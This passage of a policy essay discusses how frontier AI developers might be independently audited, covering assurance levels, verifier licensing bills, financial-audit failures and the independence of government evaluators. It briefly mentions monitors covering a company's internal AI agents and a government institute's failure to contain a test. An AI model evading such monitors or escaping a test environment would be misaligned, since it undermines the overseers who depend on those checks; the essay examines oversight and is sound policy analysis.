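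A company that missed a deadline would face embarrassment but no penalty. That could change, because the White House is considering turning the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The missing definitions would then matter much more.

### Levels of assurance

Two honest audits can justify very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much an auditor had to take on trust.

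| Level | What the audit involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly reaches conclusions about a particular system | The best existing practice, and the recommended starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | The auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
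| AAL-3 | The auditor takes still less for granted and covers the full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's work inside Anthropic has some features of AAL-2, such as staff interviews and internal data, but its first report covered only the speed of research. An audit's level doesn't measure how well the company did, so customers might wrongly prefer a company that failed an AAL-2 audit to one that passed an AAL-1 audit.

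Since AI systems change constantly, Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. An annual audit like the one in Illinois would miss most changes. They would add reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

### Licenses and accreditation

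Someone also has to decide who is competent to audit. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation program with different grades and specialties, so that a firm might qualify to examine cybersecurity but not biology. A nonprofit body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The government would have the final say on the nonprofit's standards, but the nonprofit could revise them faster than a legislature could.

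According to Kalkar and colleagues, several states are setting up a similar system of independent verification organizations (IVOs), licensed expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. SB 813, a California law of September 2026, lets organizations apply for official status by demonstrating expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers do not have to use these organizations. A companion law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five organizations, and Virginia has authorized a study of the idea.

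California defines who counts as a verifier but does not require verification, while Illinois requires an audit but does not license auditors. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to be assessed every six months by verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports the bill. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed creating an industry body to test models before release. The idea came from a July essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who wants an American-led body similar to FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator.

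Kalkar and colleagues argue that these plans focus too narrowly on catastrophes and on the companies that build models. The same model can draft emails or screen job applicants, and only the second use may need an outside check. A favorable finding should therefore apply to one version of a model in one setting, not to a developer or brand. Lawmakers, not verifiers, should decide which risks require regulation, because a verifier that chose its own subjects could favor its own views or create work for itself. However, checking every risky use would spread the few qualified people over far more systems.

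### Lessons from financial auditing

Financial auditing shows that companies can open confidential records to outsiders without making them public, but also that compulsory audits can fail for years. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had approved Wirecard's accounts year after year.

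Inspecting the evaluators does not remove the problem, because inspections can be compromised too. In 2019 KPMG, another large firm, agreed to pay $50 million, partly because staff had used stolen information from the US board that inspects accounting firms to learn which audits it planned to examine, and had revised their work in advance. An AI inspectorate that hired from a field as small as AI evaluation would have to guard against similar leaks.

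Financial auditors also have an easier task in that they can ask a bank whether an account holds the money a company claims, and they work to detailed rules that took decades to develop. AI auditors have no comparable way to confirm that a model will never help a terrorist. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but such standards barely exist for the safety of frontier models, so two competent auditors could read that phrase differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same company.

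### Government evaluators

Government evaluators do not need a developer's money, and they can draw on classified knowledge. But AISI and CAISI rely on voluntary agreements for early access to models, and neither can stop a release. American policy has also been unsteady. The Trump administration took a hands-off approach until May 2026, when it announced CAISI's latest testing agreements. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reported that these were renegotiated versions of deals from Joe Biden's presidency.

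In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) says its mission is to give governments evidence about how safe frontier models are. The public is thus a secondary audience, and details of a developer's safeguards often have to stay private. Still, AISI has published unflattering results about both OpenAI and Anthropic, and an account of its own failure to contain a test. This is fairly good evidence that it can criticize the companies it depends on for access.

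Less is publicly known about how the American government reaches its verdicts. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, writes that the administration uses a secret security framework to evaluate which frontier models companies can release. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the records and sued to get them. The government handed over 132 pages, which Marcus says revealed the framework only "very partly". Some secrecy is reasonable in a test for weapons risks, but if the criteria are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply the same rules to every company.

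In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that a White House office had recently asked officials at CAISSI, an independent division of the Commerce Department, to report to it informally. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), which carried the story, noted that the request had raised concerns about CAISSI's independence. The president already has authority over the Commerce Department, and White House staff have good reasons to want early warning of a dangerous model. A request for information also does not show that anyone changed a result.

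The informality is the main problem, because a phone call may leave none of the records that Congress or a court could examine under a formal reporting line. The White House also has favorites and adversaries among the developers. After Trump's order against using Anthropic's technology, a harsh evaluation of Anthropic or a lenient one of a competitor would be harder to believe, even if correct.

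Kalkar and colleagues report that a draft federal bill from June 2026 would make the center the main licensing authority for verification organizations. An administration with influence over the center could then affect which private evaluators were allowed to work, as well as the results of the government's own tests.

Having a second government repeat the test offers partial protection. AISI and CAISSI have already examined Kimi K3 together, but a joint study of a Chinese model is a weak test of CAISSI's independence. A better test would be for both institutes to evaluate the same American model separately, each finishing its report before seeing the other's.

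### The case against mandatory audits

The scientific objection to compulsory audits is that evaluators cannot yet measure what an audit would need to certify. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests cannot establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, reliably forecast what future models will do or robustly assess the risks from models that act by themselves. A compulsory audit might give official approval to conclusions that the science does not support.

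This is a strong argument against certifying that a model is safe, but a much weaker one against auditing a company's conduct. An auditor can find out from records and interviews whether the company released the version it tested, whether its monitors cover every internal agent, and whether staff investigated the last serious alarm. The paper considers evaluations valuable and objects only to making them the main way of ensuring safety.

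The shortage of evaluators is a more immediate problem. All six signatories of the accord have to hire an auditor by the same day, and METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are already working with Anthropic or OpenAI. If the law requires more audits than competent teams can perform, less competent teams will do some of them. Supporters reply that firms will not train auditors until they expect steady demand, and that Illinois has given them until 2028. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that small specialists form consortia.

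Large consultancies could expand faster, but they may be less independent. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has worked with Accenture to build a full evaluation practice. This adds an evaluator, but customers might reasonably wonder how critical the practice would be of the company that helped create it.

Opponents also fear that audits will become box-ticking. An auditor who follows a checklist is easy to defend in court, and a company can prepare for a checklist without becoming safer. Brundage and colleagues share this concern and would let auditors choose their own methods and widen an investigation when they find something unexpected. But this freedom makes verdicts harder to compare and gives companies more reason to look for an auditor with lenient methods. A sensible compromise would be to require every audit to answer a short list of fixed questions and leave the rest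 to the auditor.

A different criticism comes from people who want stricter rules. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluators have the burden of proof backwards, because companies can carry on until an outsider shows that a particular system is dangerous. It says companies should instead have to show that a system is safe before they continue, and quotes AISI's admission that its tests are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety".

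An audit law could forbid a release until an independent auditor had found the evidence of safety sufficient. Neither the Illinois act nor the accord does this. Nobody can yet prove an upper limit on what a model can do, so a strict version of the rule might block every new frontier model. Its supporters may consider that the right result, but most legislators who favor audits have proposed something much milder.
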